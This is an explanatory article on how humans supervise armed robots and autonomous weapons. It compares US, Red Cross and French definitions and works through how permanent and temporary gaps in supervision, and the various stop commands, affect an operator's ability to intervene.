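# Human supervision of armed robots: permanent and temporary absence, and how autonomous mode is switched off

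## What does it mean for an armed robot to act without human supervision?

An armed robot is a machine that carries a weapon, senses its surroundings and works with no crew on board. Armed robots include flying drones, driverless boats and ground vehicles, and motorized guns on fixed mounts. People operate many of them remotely. Some also have an autonomous mode, in which the robot selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

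Human supervision means that a person receives information about what the robot is doing, can understand it, and can stop or change it in time. A robot in autonomous mode can still be supervised. For example, a ship's gun can pick its own targets while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. Conversely, a missile can fly towards a target that a person chose without anybody being able to stop or redirect it. Much of the confusion in public argument about "killer robots" comes from treating the question of who or what picks the target as the same as whether anybody can still step in.

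### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person directs the robot's movements and fires its weapon over a radio, cable or satellite link. In automation, a machine follows a fixed rule, as when a mine explodes under enough weight. Autonomy usually means something more flexible, in which the machine applies its rules to whatever its sensors detect in surroundings that its user cannot fully describe beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2019), drawing on experience with civilian robots, describes autonomous systems as operating without human intervention, based on interaction with their environment. A mine arguably fits that description too. Automation and autonomy differ in degree, and the main definitions of autonomous weapons depend instead on which tasks people have left to the machine, however simple it may be.

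A robot may do some of those tasks by itself and need a person for others. One drone may navigate by itself while a person chooses the target and gives the order to fire. Another may need a pilot to reach the area, then find and attack vehicles there without help. It is therefore more exact to call a function autonomous than to call a whole robot autonomous. A robot can also change mode during a mission. It might take off under remote control, cross a jammed front line on its own navigation, and enter autonomous mode only over the target area.

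Altius drones, made by the American arms company Anduril, can operate with more or less human supervision depending on their settings. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an Altius can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who watches and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, however, the chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. Inspecting the hardware would not reveal which of these arrangements a given drone uses.

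### One attack, step by step

An engagement is one attack, from the selection of a target to the weapon's effect. Detection and identification come before it, and an assessment of the result comes after. A ship's close-in gun runs through the whole sequence in seconds. It fires rapidly, has its own radar, and is the ship's last defence against missiles. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, named the American version, the Phalanx, among examples of autonomy that the US military has used for decades.

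The radar detects an object in the air. The gun's computer then identifies it, but only by comparing its speed, course and other measurements with a target profile, a generalised description of the things the gun should shoot. If several objects match, the computer ranks them and selects one. The gun then fires. The radar shows whether the object is still coming, and the gun either fires again or turns to the next target.

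Under *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous as long as an operator decides which individual targets, or which specific group of targets, to engage. Its software may still find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target.

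### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Specialists describe a person's place in this sequence in relation to a "loop", a term borrowed from control engineering. A person *in the loop* approves each attack, and the sequence stops before firing until they do. A person *on the loop* watches and can stop an attack, but the sequence continues if they do nothing. A person *out of the loop* cannot intervene.

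In-the-loop and on-the-loop weapons differ in what they do when the human gives no input. If the person falls asleep or the radio fails, an in-the-loop weapon does not fire, while an on-the-loop weapon keeps firing unless its designers have built in some other response. An on-the-loop weapon can therefore become an out-of-the-loop weapon mid-mission without anyone changing a setting.

Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its "operator-supervised" autonomous ones. The match is useful but loose, because the American categories depend heavily on who selects the target, and a person's influence may end once the target is selected. The Pentagon classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the targets the crew chose. After launch, the crew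 may be unable to call the missile back. Similarly, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but after losing the pilot's signal each drone could adjust its course and detonate with no human in the loop.

Officials also use the terms loosely. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handled the directive's 2023 revision, calls the supposed requirement for a human in the loop a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The revised text supports him. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise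 by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and it contains no general rule that a person must approve each shot.

### What supervision takes

A person on the loop supervises an armed robot only if five conditions hold at the same time, and any one of them can fail even when the other four hold.

The person needs to know where the robot is, what mode it is in and what it is about to attack. They must also understand this information, which is harder than receiving it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* states that users must know both the weapon and the surroundings in which they use it. An operator who knows the console well may still not know that a market opens in the target area on Thursdays. The person also needs the authority to stop an attack. A technician who must ask an officer before aborting may watch a mistake happen while waiting for an answer. The stop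 command needs a working channel, since a stop button does nothing if jamming has cut the link. All this has to happen before the point of no return, the last moment at which a stop command can still prevent the weapon's effect.

A person at a screen may easily meet only some of these conditions. If the video from a drone arrives clearly but the enemy has jammed the channel that carries commands to it, the operator has information, and probably understanding, but cannot intervene. If the command link works but the display shows only a coloured box around a vehicle, without indicating why the software put it there, the operator can stop the attack but has no good basis for deciding whether to. With machine learning, a better display may not solve this problem, because the people who use such software, and sometimes those who review it, may be unable to explain its output.

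Having enough time to intervene is the condition for supervision that fails most predictably. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres in ten seconds. In that time, the sailor at a close-in gun would have to notice the track, work out whether it might be a friendly aircraft, and reach the switch before the gun opens fire. The sailor may only be able to prevent the second burst. Grounded Curiosity suggests that designers may need to keep such systems at human speed. That seems reasonable for a vehicle on patrol, but it would defeat the purpose of a gun built to react faster than its crew. The better safeguard for the gun is to restrict what it can shoot at and when it is on.

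The American category of operator-supervised weapons covers those designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions. This includes a condition about time, but the condition applies to the weapon's design. A drone whose link is jammed for an hour therefore still counts as supervised, even though nobody can supervise it during that hour.

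### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition. The two most common, from the Pentagon and the Red Cross, agree on the main points but differ in the details.

The U.S. Department of Defense's January 2023 directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons with a supervisor who can override them are a subtype of autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools, unarmed platforms or unguided munitions. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive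 within 90 days.

The Red Cross definition, in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), likewise covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches the target profile, which may be a shape, a heat or radar signature, a weight or a speed. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The definition includes mines and some loitering munitions (explosive drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target). It excludes weapons whose autonomy is limited to navigation or to locking on to a target that somebody has already defined, as well as programs that only advise a human commander.

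| Weapon | American category (2023) | Autonomous for the Red Cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot flies and fires by remote control | Not autonomous | No |
| Missile homing on a target that a person chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Close-in gun in automatic mode, with an operator who can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Loitering munition that finds and attacks targets by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
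| Land mine | Outside the directive | Yes |

Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and neither requires that the weapon kill. Many diplomats speak of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, but Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, drop the adjective on the ground that lethality depends on how people use a weapon rather than on its design. They also draw out what the reliance on sensors does to the human decision. A person can commit to using force much earlier than with older weapons, on assumptions about what the scene will look like when the strike comes. (France divides the field differently again, separating fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones that stay under human command.)

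The American distinction between selecting a group of targets and naming only a class of targets is not always clear. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones search for individual tanks nearby. The 2023 wording does not settle whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected, so a weapon could change from semi-autonomous to autonomous because the enemy moved.

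A second dispute over the wording seems less serious. The Pentagon changed "human operator" in its 2012 text to "operator" in the 2023 text, and *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* contains the argument that this leaves room for machines to operate other machines. But under the directive's own list of definitions, only a person can be an operator. The argument therefore works only if "person" has its legal sense, which includes companies, and that is an unlikely reading of a manual for weapons crews.

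### Weapons whose autonomy is in dispute

The close-in gun is an easy case because its automatic mode is well known and its operator can hold fire. The SGR-A1 is harder to classify. Samsung Techwin, a South Korean company, developed this sentry gun, a fixed machine gun with cameras, for the border with North Korea. Critics have pointed to accounts of an automatic mode in which the gun could fire without anyone's approval. The company has maintained that the gun can keep watch automatically but cannot by itself open fire on a person it detects. The soldier is in the loop if the company is right and at most on the loop if the critics are, and the gun looks the same from outside in both cases.

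The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, but whether it counts as autonomous is open to argument. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. This reading is supported by the fact that the launch crew does not pick out a particular radar, and a type of radar is a class of targets, not a specific group. Someone who considers the Harpy less autonomous could reply that it only homes on a signal, much as older anti-radar missiles do, and that the crew made the real choice when it set the area and the kind of emitter.

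It is unclear whether the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, selected its own targets in Libya. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used weapons programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Some analysts took this as proof of full autonomy. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. A missing connection would mean that nobody could intervene late in the flight, but an operator could still have marked the target before the link was lost or switched off. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the drone found the target itself, but it describes what the weapon was programmed to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of a particular strike.

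According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are a long-standing exception. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what may be a newer one, a 2024 attack near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. If that is accurate, people decided where and when to attack, and the drones selected which soldiers to kill. However, arms companies have commercial reasons to make their products sound more or less autonomous than they are.

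## When is the absence of supervision permanent, and when is it temporary?

Supervision is permanently absent when no one can supervise the robot at any point between its activation and the end of its mission. It is temporarily absent when it stops during the mission and people expect it to resume. Because missions vary so much in length, a permanent absence can be far shorter than a temporary one. For example, a guided shell that flies for forty seconds without a radio is permanently unsupervised, while an underwater drone that keeps silent for nine days and then surfaces to report is temporarily unsupervised.

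While supervision is absent, nobody can be sure that it will return. A drone that loses its link at minute 30 may reconnect at minute 40, or the enemy may shoot it down at minute 39. If it is shot down, the absence was not permanent in the strict sense, because an operator could supervise the first 30 minutes, but it was permanent for everything the drone did after that. Calling an absence temporary is therefore a prediction, and its reliability depends mostly on why supervision is absent.

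### Why supervision goes missing

Some weapons have no communication link through which anyone could intervene. The crew that lays a simple sea mine chooses where it goes and what kind of ship will set it off, but nobody can control it afterwards. Designers leave out the link because it adds cost and weight, an enemy may jam or hijack it, and a transmitter gives away its position. In *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, the French members of parliament de Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020) report that specialists could imagine only two uses for a weapon entirely beyond its owner's control: terrorism, and a retreating army leaving armed machines behind to slow its pursuers, as armies have done with minefields. They judged that the second use would put the army outside any legal framework.

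In other cases a link exists, but commanders plan to do without it for a while. Aircraft may cut communications when they are the first to enter defended airspace, and de Ganay and Gouttefarde also point out that no link works deep under water. The final dive of a loitering munition can be another planned gap. The operator may have watched the target for an hour and still be unable to call off the attack in the last two seconds. Supervision never resumes, since the munition destroys itself, but the gap is short and somebody saw the target just before it began. People generally know in advance when a planned gap will start and roughly where the robot will be, so they can forbid attacks during that period.

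Supervision can also end without warning, through accident or enemy action. A hill can block the signal, a ground station can crash, and a jammer can drown out the operator's commands. The robot may begin to do more by itself just as the operator loses contact. Pelliard, in *Ethique et systèmes d'armes autonomes*, accepts that a drone normally operated remotely may continue autonomously after losing contact with its controller, if commanders have set the limits of its mission beforehand.

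Supervision can also lapse while all the equipment works. An operator who has watched four hours of correct identifications may stop checking them. France's Defense Ethics Committee, in its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), warned the defence ministry that automation can make soldiers' attention wander and lead them to trust the machine blindly. A robot can detect a lost link and react to it, but it cannot detect an inattentive operator unless its designers have added a check for this. Without such a check, the lapse triggers no alarm and the log does not record when it began.

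One cause can also follow another. A drone may go silent for ten minutes as planned and then fail to reconnect because the enemy is jamming the frequency.

### The four levels of French doctrine

The CICDE, the French armed forces' joint centre for concepts, doctrine and experimentation, sorts robots by how much they do without a person. In *Dissuader demain de l'emploi d'armes nouvelles*, the retired general Sainte-Claire Deville traces the scheme to a July 2018 exploratory document.

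| CICDE level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | A few automatic functions, such as returning to base if contact breaks | A crew does all its usual work from a distance, as with the Reaper drone |
| Supervised | Navigation, observation and aiming | An operator watches constantly, designates targets and decides when to use weapons |
| Semi-autonomous | Also target designation and weapon use, under programming that it cannot alter | Commanders set the programming, the rules of engagement, and limits in space and time |
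| Fully autonomous | Its mission, possibly outside its initial programming | Nobody can control or deactivate it |

France defines "semi-autonomous" more broadly than the Pentagon's directive, under which an operator still selects the targets. A French semi-autonomous weapon may designate and attack targets by itself, as long as it stays within its programming. A drone that France classes as semi-autonomous could therefore count as autonomous under the directive.

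At this semi-autonomous level, the absence of supervision is temporary. Under the doctrine, a mobile robot is expected to have a link through which commanders can define, change or halt its mission. The doctrine also allows for contact to break, or for commanders to interrupt it for stealth or because the robot has entered different surroundings. After an unintended break, the robot must keep strictly to the last orders it received. Those orders may be to return, or to finish the mission and then wait on standby until contact resumes. Contact may not resume until the mission is complete, so a robot at this level may make all its remaining attacks without supervision.

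A fully autonomous system, in the CICDE's sense, is not subordinate to the chain of command, and the centre infers that nobody can control it or switch it off. A torpedo without a guidance wire cannot be recalled either, so supervision is permanently absent in both cases. But the torpedo follows the orders its crew set, which nobody can now change, whereas the fully autonomous system may depart from its orders. The four levels have no obvious place for the torpedo, or for any other mobile weapon that follows its orders but cannot be reached.

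A second French scale draws the line at whether an operator can deactivate the robot. The researcher Thierry Berthier proposed its six levels, L0 to L5, which de Ganay and Gouttefarde adopted in their report. At L4 the robot chooses its targets and fires, but an operator can deactivate it and take back control. At L5 the operator can stop the robot only by destroying it. According to *IA embarquée et autonomie décisionnelle*, a report from EGE, a French school of economic intelligence, France deliberately caps its systems at L4.

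Like the American category of operator-supervised weapons, these levels describe a robot's design. While an L4 robot is jammed, it is still classified as L4, but its operator can do no more than the operator of an L5 robot.

### LAWS and PALWS

In April 2021, the French Defense Ethics Committee defined a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a lethal weapon whose programming allows it to change its own rules of operation, particularly the rules for engaging targets, beyond a determined framework of use. Such a weapon can also compute decisions to act without any assessment of the situation by human command.

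A partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) stays within the framework. After assessing the situation, commanders assign it critical tasks under their own responsibility, such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets, within limits of space and time and under set conditions. A PALWS must also have technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures and misuse, and that stop commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and to report.

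Neither definition mentions a radio link or an off switch. On a plain reading, a weapon could be out of contact for its whole mission and still be a PALWS, provided a commander assessed the situation before launch and the safeguards were in place. The duty to report would be hard to fulfil, though, if the weapon sent nothing back. French usage therefore does not define a LAWS by the permanent absence of supervision.

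The distinction rests on the phrase "beyond a determined framework". The Defense Ethics Committee accepts that a PALWS may carry machine-learning software able to change its own rules, or those of another PALWS, during a mission, though the chain of command must prevail. Such changes are acceptable only within the framework, so a great deal depends on how narrowly it is defined. It could be as narrow as "attack armoured vehicles in this valley before noon" or as broad as "defend the province". Pelliard thinks that weapons may well become able, in the medium term, to work out detailed rules of engagement from a very general framework, which would leave the rules that people set much vaguer. Even if such a weapon never went beyond its framework, it would come close to what the committee wants to prohibit.

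The committee also concedes that it cannot rule out exceptional cases in which commanders might accept overriding the specifications for the military advantage it would bring. It concludes that proper use by soldiers is not enough to separate PALWS from LAWS, and that technical and organisational safeguards are also needed. That seems right, but the difference between the two classes then depends on engineering and procedure, which an outsider can hardly inspect.

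### Does any existing weapon count as a LAWS?

The committee notes that the CICDE and French diplomats in Geneva reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that "do not yet exist". France has renounced lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), but an obvious objection is that it has given up nothing. Jeangène Vilmer (2021) raises this objection in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, although he sat on the committee. He asks whether France has defined LAWS as something "nobody ever wanted", and whether this legitimises the more realistic class of partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS). He calls this a legitimate concern.

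The parliamentary inquiry strengthens the objection. De Ganay and Gouttefarde found that a fully autonomous lethal weapon is of no operational interest to the armed forces, and Berthier told them that no military leader would accept a machine he could not control. If so, the renunciation covers a weapon that military leaders would have rejected anyway.

Jeangène Vilmer replies that the committee did not intend to legitimise anything. He argues that people tend to treat autonomy as something a weapon either has or lacks, when engineers add it by degrees. Setting aside the extreme case lets the discussion turn to weapons that armies might really use, which remain unacceptable unless they meet a list of conditions. This answers the charge about motive, but defining LAWS narrowly does little harm only if those conditions are strict. If they are loose, refusing LAWS protects nobody.

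Two other French arguments are weaker. de Ganay and Gouttefarde object that broad definitions include remotely operated drones, such as those French troops flew in the Sahel, and automatic weapons that armies have used for decades. The objection about automatic weapons is fair, since the Red Cross definition includes mines, but the one about drones does not apply to that definition. A draft resolution of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) adopts the Red Cross definition and expressly excludes remotely controlled systems over which a person keeps full control. Gouttefarde also told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale that autonomy is necessarily full, because the word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". That would make "partially autonomous" a contradiction, yet the ethics committee made it an official category nine months after the inquiry reported.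 The ethics committee uses "autonomy" as roboticists do, for a machine's ability to operate by itself within specifications that people have set.

The narrow definition of LAWS also requires a system able to "modify its own programming". According to the committee, some experts regard this as a contradiction in terms, because a person must have programmed that ability too. If they are right, no weapon will ever meet the definition, however capable it becomes.

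Jeangène Vilmer would class several real weapons as PALWS, including the Israeli Harop and Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions, the American Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs and the American drone ship Sea Hunter. He counts mines and some air-defence systems as merely automated because they always react in the same way to the same stimulus. The mine, perhaps the clearest example of a weapon without supervision, is therefore neither a LAWS nor a PALWS. The French categories sort weapons by how flexible their software is, so a weapon's category is a poor guide to whether anybody can intervene.

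The committee comes close to conceding this in its appendix. It notes that the Red Cross would call some of the CICDE's "semi-autonomous" systems autonomous. It adds that a weapon that is autonomous in the Red Cross sense could be described as a semi-autonomous system without any communication link and placed just below "fully autonomous". The four levels lack this step, which is where the torpedo belongs, since it follows its instructions but cannot be contacted. The committee also says that the difference is significant for certain weapons already in service. France and the Red Cross may therefore disagree less about what weapons can do than about which of them should be called autonomous.

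French writers use both narrow and wider definitions of a LAWS. de Ganay and Gouttefarde also endorse a wider one, under which a LAWS can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. A robot at L4 could meet that description, yet they insist that only L5 counts. Pelliard starts from the wider definition and finds it hard to maintain today that no such weapons exist. Sainte-Claire Deville, who defines a LAWS as able to set its own objectives, doubted on technical grounds the report that a Turkish drone had acted without human intervention in Libya. Readers of such denials need to know which definition the writer uses, because a drone could have picked its own target in Libya without being anything like a LAWS in the committee's sense.

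The wording also has diplomatic uses. Jeangène Vilmer complains in *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022) that states and campaign groups exploit the problem of definition to block discussion. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its content or legal status. An instrument limited to LAWS in the French sense would not cover any of the weapons on Jeangène Vilmer's list.

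### A patrol with a fifteen-minute gap

An invented example shows how much a temporary gap in supervision can matter. A ground robot patrols for 60 minutes in autonomous mode. Its link fails at minute 20 and returns at minute 35. Objects that match its target profile appear once every ten minutes on average, and the robot attacks each one as soon as it appears.

The expected number of attacks is 0.1 × 60 = 6 over the whole patrol and 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 during the gap. If targets arrive at random and independently, the number in the gap follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that no target appears in the gap is then e^(−1.5), or about 22%, so the chance of at least one unsupervised attack is about 78%. The chance of three or more is 19%. To bring the chance of any unsupervised attack below 10%, the gap would have to shrink from fifteen minutes to about 63 seconds.

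Even these figures slightly overstate how well the robot is supervised. An operator who needs half a minute to judge a target and send a stop command cannot prevent an attack on a target that appears ten seconds before the link fails.

The calculation also assumes that link failures are unrelated to where the targets are. This is rarely true of jamming, because armies tend to place jammers near the forces they want to protect. The risk can therefore depend heavily on what caused the gap, even when the length is the same. If targets were three times as common during the gap, the expected number of unsupervised attacks would rise to 4.5 and the chance of at least one to 99%. Planned radio silence over empty sea might bring both figures close to zero.

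For a target attacked while the link is down, a temporary absence of supervision has the same effect as a permanent one. Suppose that at minute 27 the robot attacks a truck that an operator would have recognised as an ambulance. The link comes back eight minutes later, too late to protect the people inside.

Pelliard suggests that a commander prepare for a gap in supervision by having at least two of three means of control: limits on the mission, justified confidence that the robot will respect them, and a veto. A veto needs a working link, so the other two must both hold during the gap. Confidence is hard to justify, since a system trained to recognise threatening boats around Toulon will not suit the waters off Abu Dhabi.

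### What the distinction still settles

From minute 35 the operator can intervene again and stop any of the remaining attacks, of which there are 2.5 on average. If the absence were permanent, nobody could stop any of the six attacks.

The return of contact matters most when the robot's errors share a cause. If its software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, it will probably keep doing so. An operator who reconnects and sees a burning tractor can end the patrol, or at least forbid attacks on vehicles. The pattern of the gaps therefore matters as well as their total length. Leaving reaction time aside, three gaps of five minutes produce the same 1.5 expected attacks as a single gap of fifteen, but the operator has a chance to notice the error after the first five minutes. This works only if the robot has kept a record of what it did and the operator can make sense of it quickly.

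Orders can change as well. If a ceasefire begins at minute 30 and the link to the robot on patrol returns five minutes later, the robot would carry out an expected 0.5 attacks in breach of the ceasefire. A robot that nobody can reach would continue for the remaining half hour and carry out an expected three. Surrenders and the arrival of friendly troops raise the same problem.

A temporary absence of supervision can be more dangerous than a permanent one. The guided shell with a forty-second flight makes one attack, at a place that somebody chose less than a minute earlier. The patrol robot may make two or three attacks during its temporary gap, on targets that no person has seen. A commander who knows whether the absence is permanent knows what can still be put right later. To judge the danger in the meantime, the commander also needs to know how long the gap lasts, what the robot may attack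 during it, and who is likely to be nearby.

Proposed rules differ on whether they allow any gap in supervision. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) draws on a survey of expert views by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University. Some formulas in the survey require "potential for timely intervention", while stricter ones require direct control and supervision "at all times". The stricter wording would rule out most work in deep water, and it would rule out the patrol as soon as the link failed, even if the robot did not fire. A requirement of timely intervention could allow the patrol if the robot attacked nothing between minutes 20 and 35, because no intervention would then come too late.

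de Ganay and Gouttefarde write that a commander must be able to take back control of a machine "at any moment", to give new orders or cancel old ones. Two pages later they describe the deep sea and defended airspace as promising places for autonomous systems, precisely because communications fail there or crews cut them. Both statements can stand only if "at any moment" allows for some interruptions, and the two members do not say how long an interruption may last or whether the robot may fire during it.

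## How can an outside operator switch autonomous mode off?

A person outside a robot can end its autonomous mode by sending it a command or by a physical act, such as pressing a button on its hull or pulling out a cable. People use "stop" for many different commands, which differ in what the robot keeps doing afterwards. A command that stops too little may leave an attack running, while one that stops too much may bring an aircraft down on a village or leave a ship undefended.

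### Six commands, from hold fire to destroy

The table orders the commands by how deeply they cut into what the robot is already doing.

| Command | What it ends | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | New shots | Movement, search, tracking, and munitions already in flight |
| Cancel one attack | The attack on one target, including a munition in flight if it can still turn away | Autonomous mode, with attacks on all other targets |
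| Leave autonomous mode | The robot's freedom to select and attack targets by itself | Navigation, sensors, and the weapon, which a person can still fire |
| Return or wait | The mission | Engine, navigation and collision avoidance |
| Disable | The weapon, the engine or all power | Anything with its own battery; explosives stay on board |
| Destroy | The robot | Falling debris, and munitions the robot has already released |

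Cancelling an attack can stop a missile already in flight, which a simple hold would not do, but the robot may select another target a second later. An operator who learns that the software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles should therefore cancel the current attack and also order a hold or take the robot out of autonomous mode.

Most of these commands work only if the robot's software executes them. A cut-off switch wired separately from the main computer works without the software, as does shooting the robot down. On Berthier's French scale, the only option left to the operator of an L5 robot is to destroy it.

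The US Navy gunnery orders collected in *Gunnery Officer* include two kinds of hold. After "check fire", a crew keeps tracking the target and keeps its firing solution, the calculated aim that lets it resume firing at once. After "cease fire", it keeps tracking but drops the solution. A robot that kept its firing solution could shoot again as soon as somebody lifted the hold.

The names also differ between services. In the US Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), a manual for air-defence units, "hold fire" is an emergency order, and the crew must stop missiles already in flight from reaching the target if technically possible. The Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense* specifies that crews do this by diverting or destroying the missile. The Army's "cease fire" lets missiles in flight continue. An operator who learned the words on one weapon could easily send the wrong order on another.

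### Switching off autonomy is not switching off the machine

The computer that selects targets may also keep a drone level, and an operator usually wants to stop only the target selection. If someone cuts all power to a quadcopter, it falls. A ground vehicle without power will probably stay where it is, perhaps unguarded and with a live round in the chamber.

The European Union's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik et al., 2026) quotes the clause as a model for judging weapons. The Act exempts military systems, however, and a safe state is harder to define for a weapon than for most machines. A patrol robot can park and lock its gun, but a fixed-wing drone cannot halt, so it has to circle or fly home. A ship's gun may have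 no safe state when a missile is approaching, because switching it off endangers the crew and leaving it on may endanger a friendly helicopter.

Some of a weapon's functions can also stay automated after autonomous mode is switched off. A manual from the US Army (2016) for Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, lists separate settings for engagement, which can be automatic or semiautomatic, and identification, which can be automatic or manual. If a crew switches only engagement to semiautomatic, people decide whether to fire, but the computer may already have labelled the target hostile. Unless the crew has another source of information, its approval may add little.

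China's 2018 position paper defines LAWS by five basic characteristics, including "impossibility for termination". In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson infer that a weapon with limited human involvement, some ability to distinguish targets and on-board fail-safes would fall outside this definition, and argue that China's standard is far too low. The wording they quote does not specify which command would count as termination. If a self-destruct charge is enough, a manufacturer could exclude almost any weapon from the definition by fitting one.

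### Controls on guns and air defences

*Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a US Navy training course, describes two main modes for the Phalanx close-in gun. In automatic mode, the gun carries out the whole engagement by itself. In manual mode, the computer still identifies the threat and recommends firing, but the operator fires the gun. A manual override also lets the operator disengage a target. Sailors can control the gun from a local panel or from a remote one in the combat information centre, where officers direct the ship's fighting.

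None of these controls can stop a shell after it is fired. This matters little for a gun, whose shells are in the air only briefly, but it matters more when similar sensors direct missiles. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their systems, SeaRAM combines the Phalanx's radar and electro-optical sensor with a missile launcher that has a longer range than the gun. A longer flight gives the crew more time to discover a mistake, but they can correct it only if the missile can accept commands in flight.

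Crews of Patriot and THAAD, another American missile-defence system, can stop the system from automatically attacking a particular target without taking it out of automatic mode. They do this by placing an "engage hold" on the target, although missiles already in flight may still intercept it. The US Army explains that crews mainly use the hold to avoid starting a second attack on a target before the first has finished, so it saves ammunition more than it prevents accidents.

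Commanders can also restrict a whole area or type of aircraft at once. Under "weapons hold", the strictest of the Army's three control statuses, units fire only in self-defence or on orders from a proper higher authority, so a weapon may still fire without such orders.

Work (2021), a former US deputy defense secretary, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence system can both "revert quickly to human control". He adds that this is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. Whether the change is quick enough depends on what is already in the air and how soon it will hit.

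### From noticing to confirming

A stop command involves six steps. The operator notices that something is wrong, decides to stop the attack, and sends the command. The robot authenticates the command by checking that it comes from someone entitled to give it, executes it, and confirms that it has done so.

Deciding takes longer when several people share the authority. Under what the US Army calls centralized control, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement. Under decentralized control, headquarters monitors the engagement and the attack goes ahead unless headquarters steps in. A stop order may then have to travel from headquarters to the battery before anybody touches a switch. The process is shorter for dangers inside a fire unit, where anyone who detects an unsafe condition can call "stop fire". The engagement may continue once the crew has corrected the problem.

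Air-defence crews can confirm on their screens that a hold is in force. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a standard for display symbols, assigns the letters EH, HF and CF to targets under an engage hold, hold fire or cease fire. The crew would still have to follow a missile in flight to find out whether it has turned away.

The steps up to execution must together take less time than remains before impact:

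t(notice) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(authenticate) + t(execute) < t(impact)

Confirmation can come later, because a stop works even if the operator never receives confirmation. But operators who want to be able to retry if no confirmation arrives must also allow time to wait for it and send the command again.

### A dive at 50 metres a second

Suppose a loitering munition dives towards a vehicle at 50 metres per second. The operator needs 4 seconds to notice that the vehicle is an ambulance and 5 seconds to decide. Sending and authenticating the command take 1 second in total, and executing it takes another second. The whole sequence takes 11 seconds, during which the munition travels 11 × 50 = 550 metres, so the point of no return is 550 metres from the target. If the ambulance's markings become visible only at 500 metres, the munition will hit it even if the operator makes no mistakes.

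An operator who has already decided, with a finger on the button, needs only the last 2 seconds and can wait until the munition is just over 100 metres away. Most of the delay is human, so a faster radio would gain little. Halving the time for sending, authenticating and executing would move the point of no return from 550 to 500 metres. Halving the time for noticing and deciding would move it to 325 metres. (How fast real operators react, especially after hours of watching, is a separate question.)

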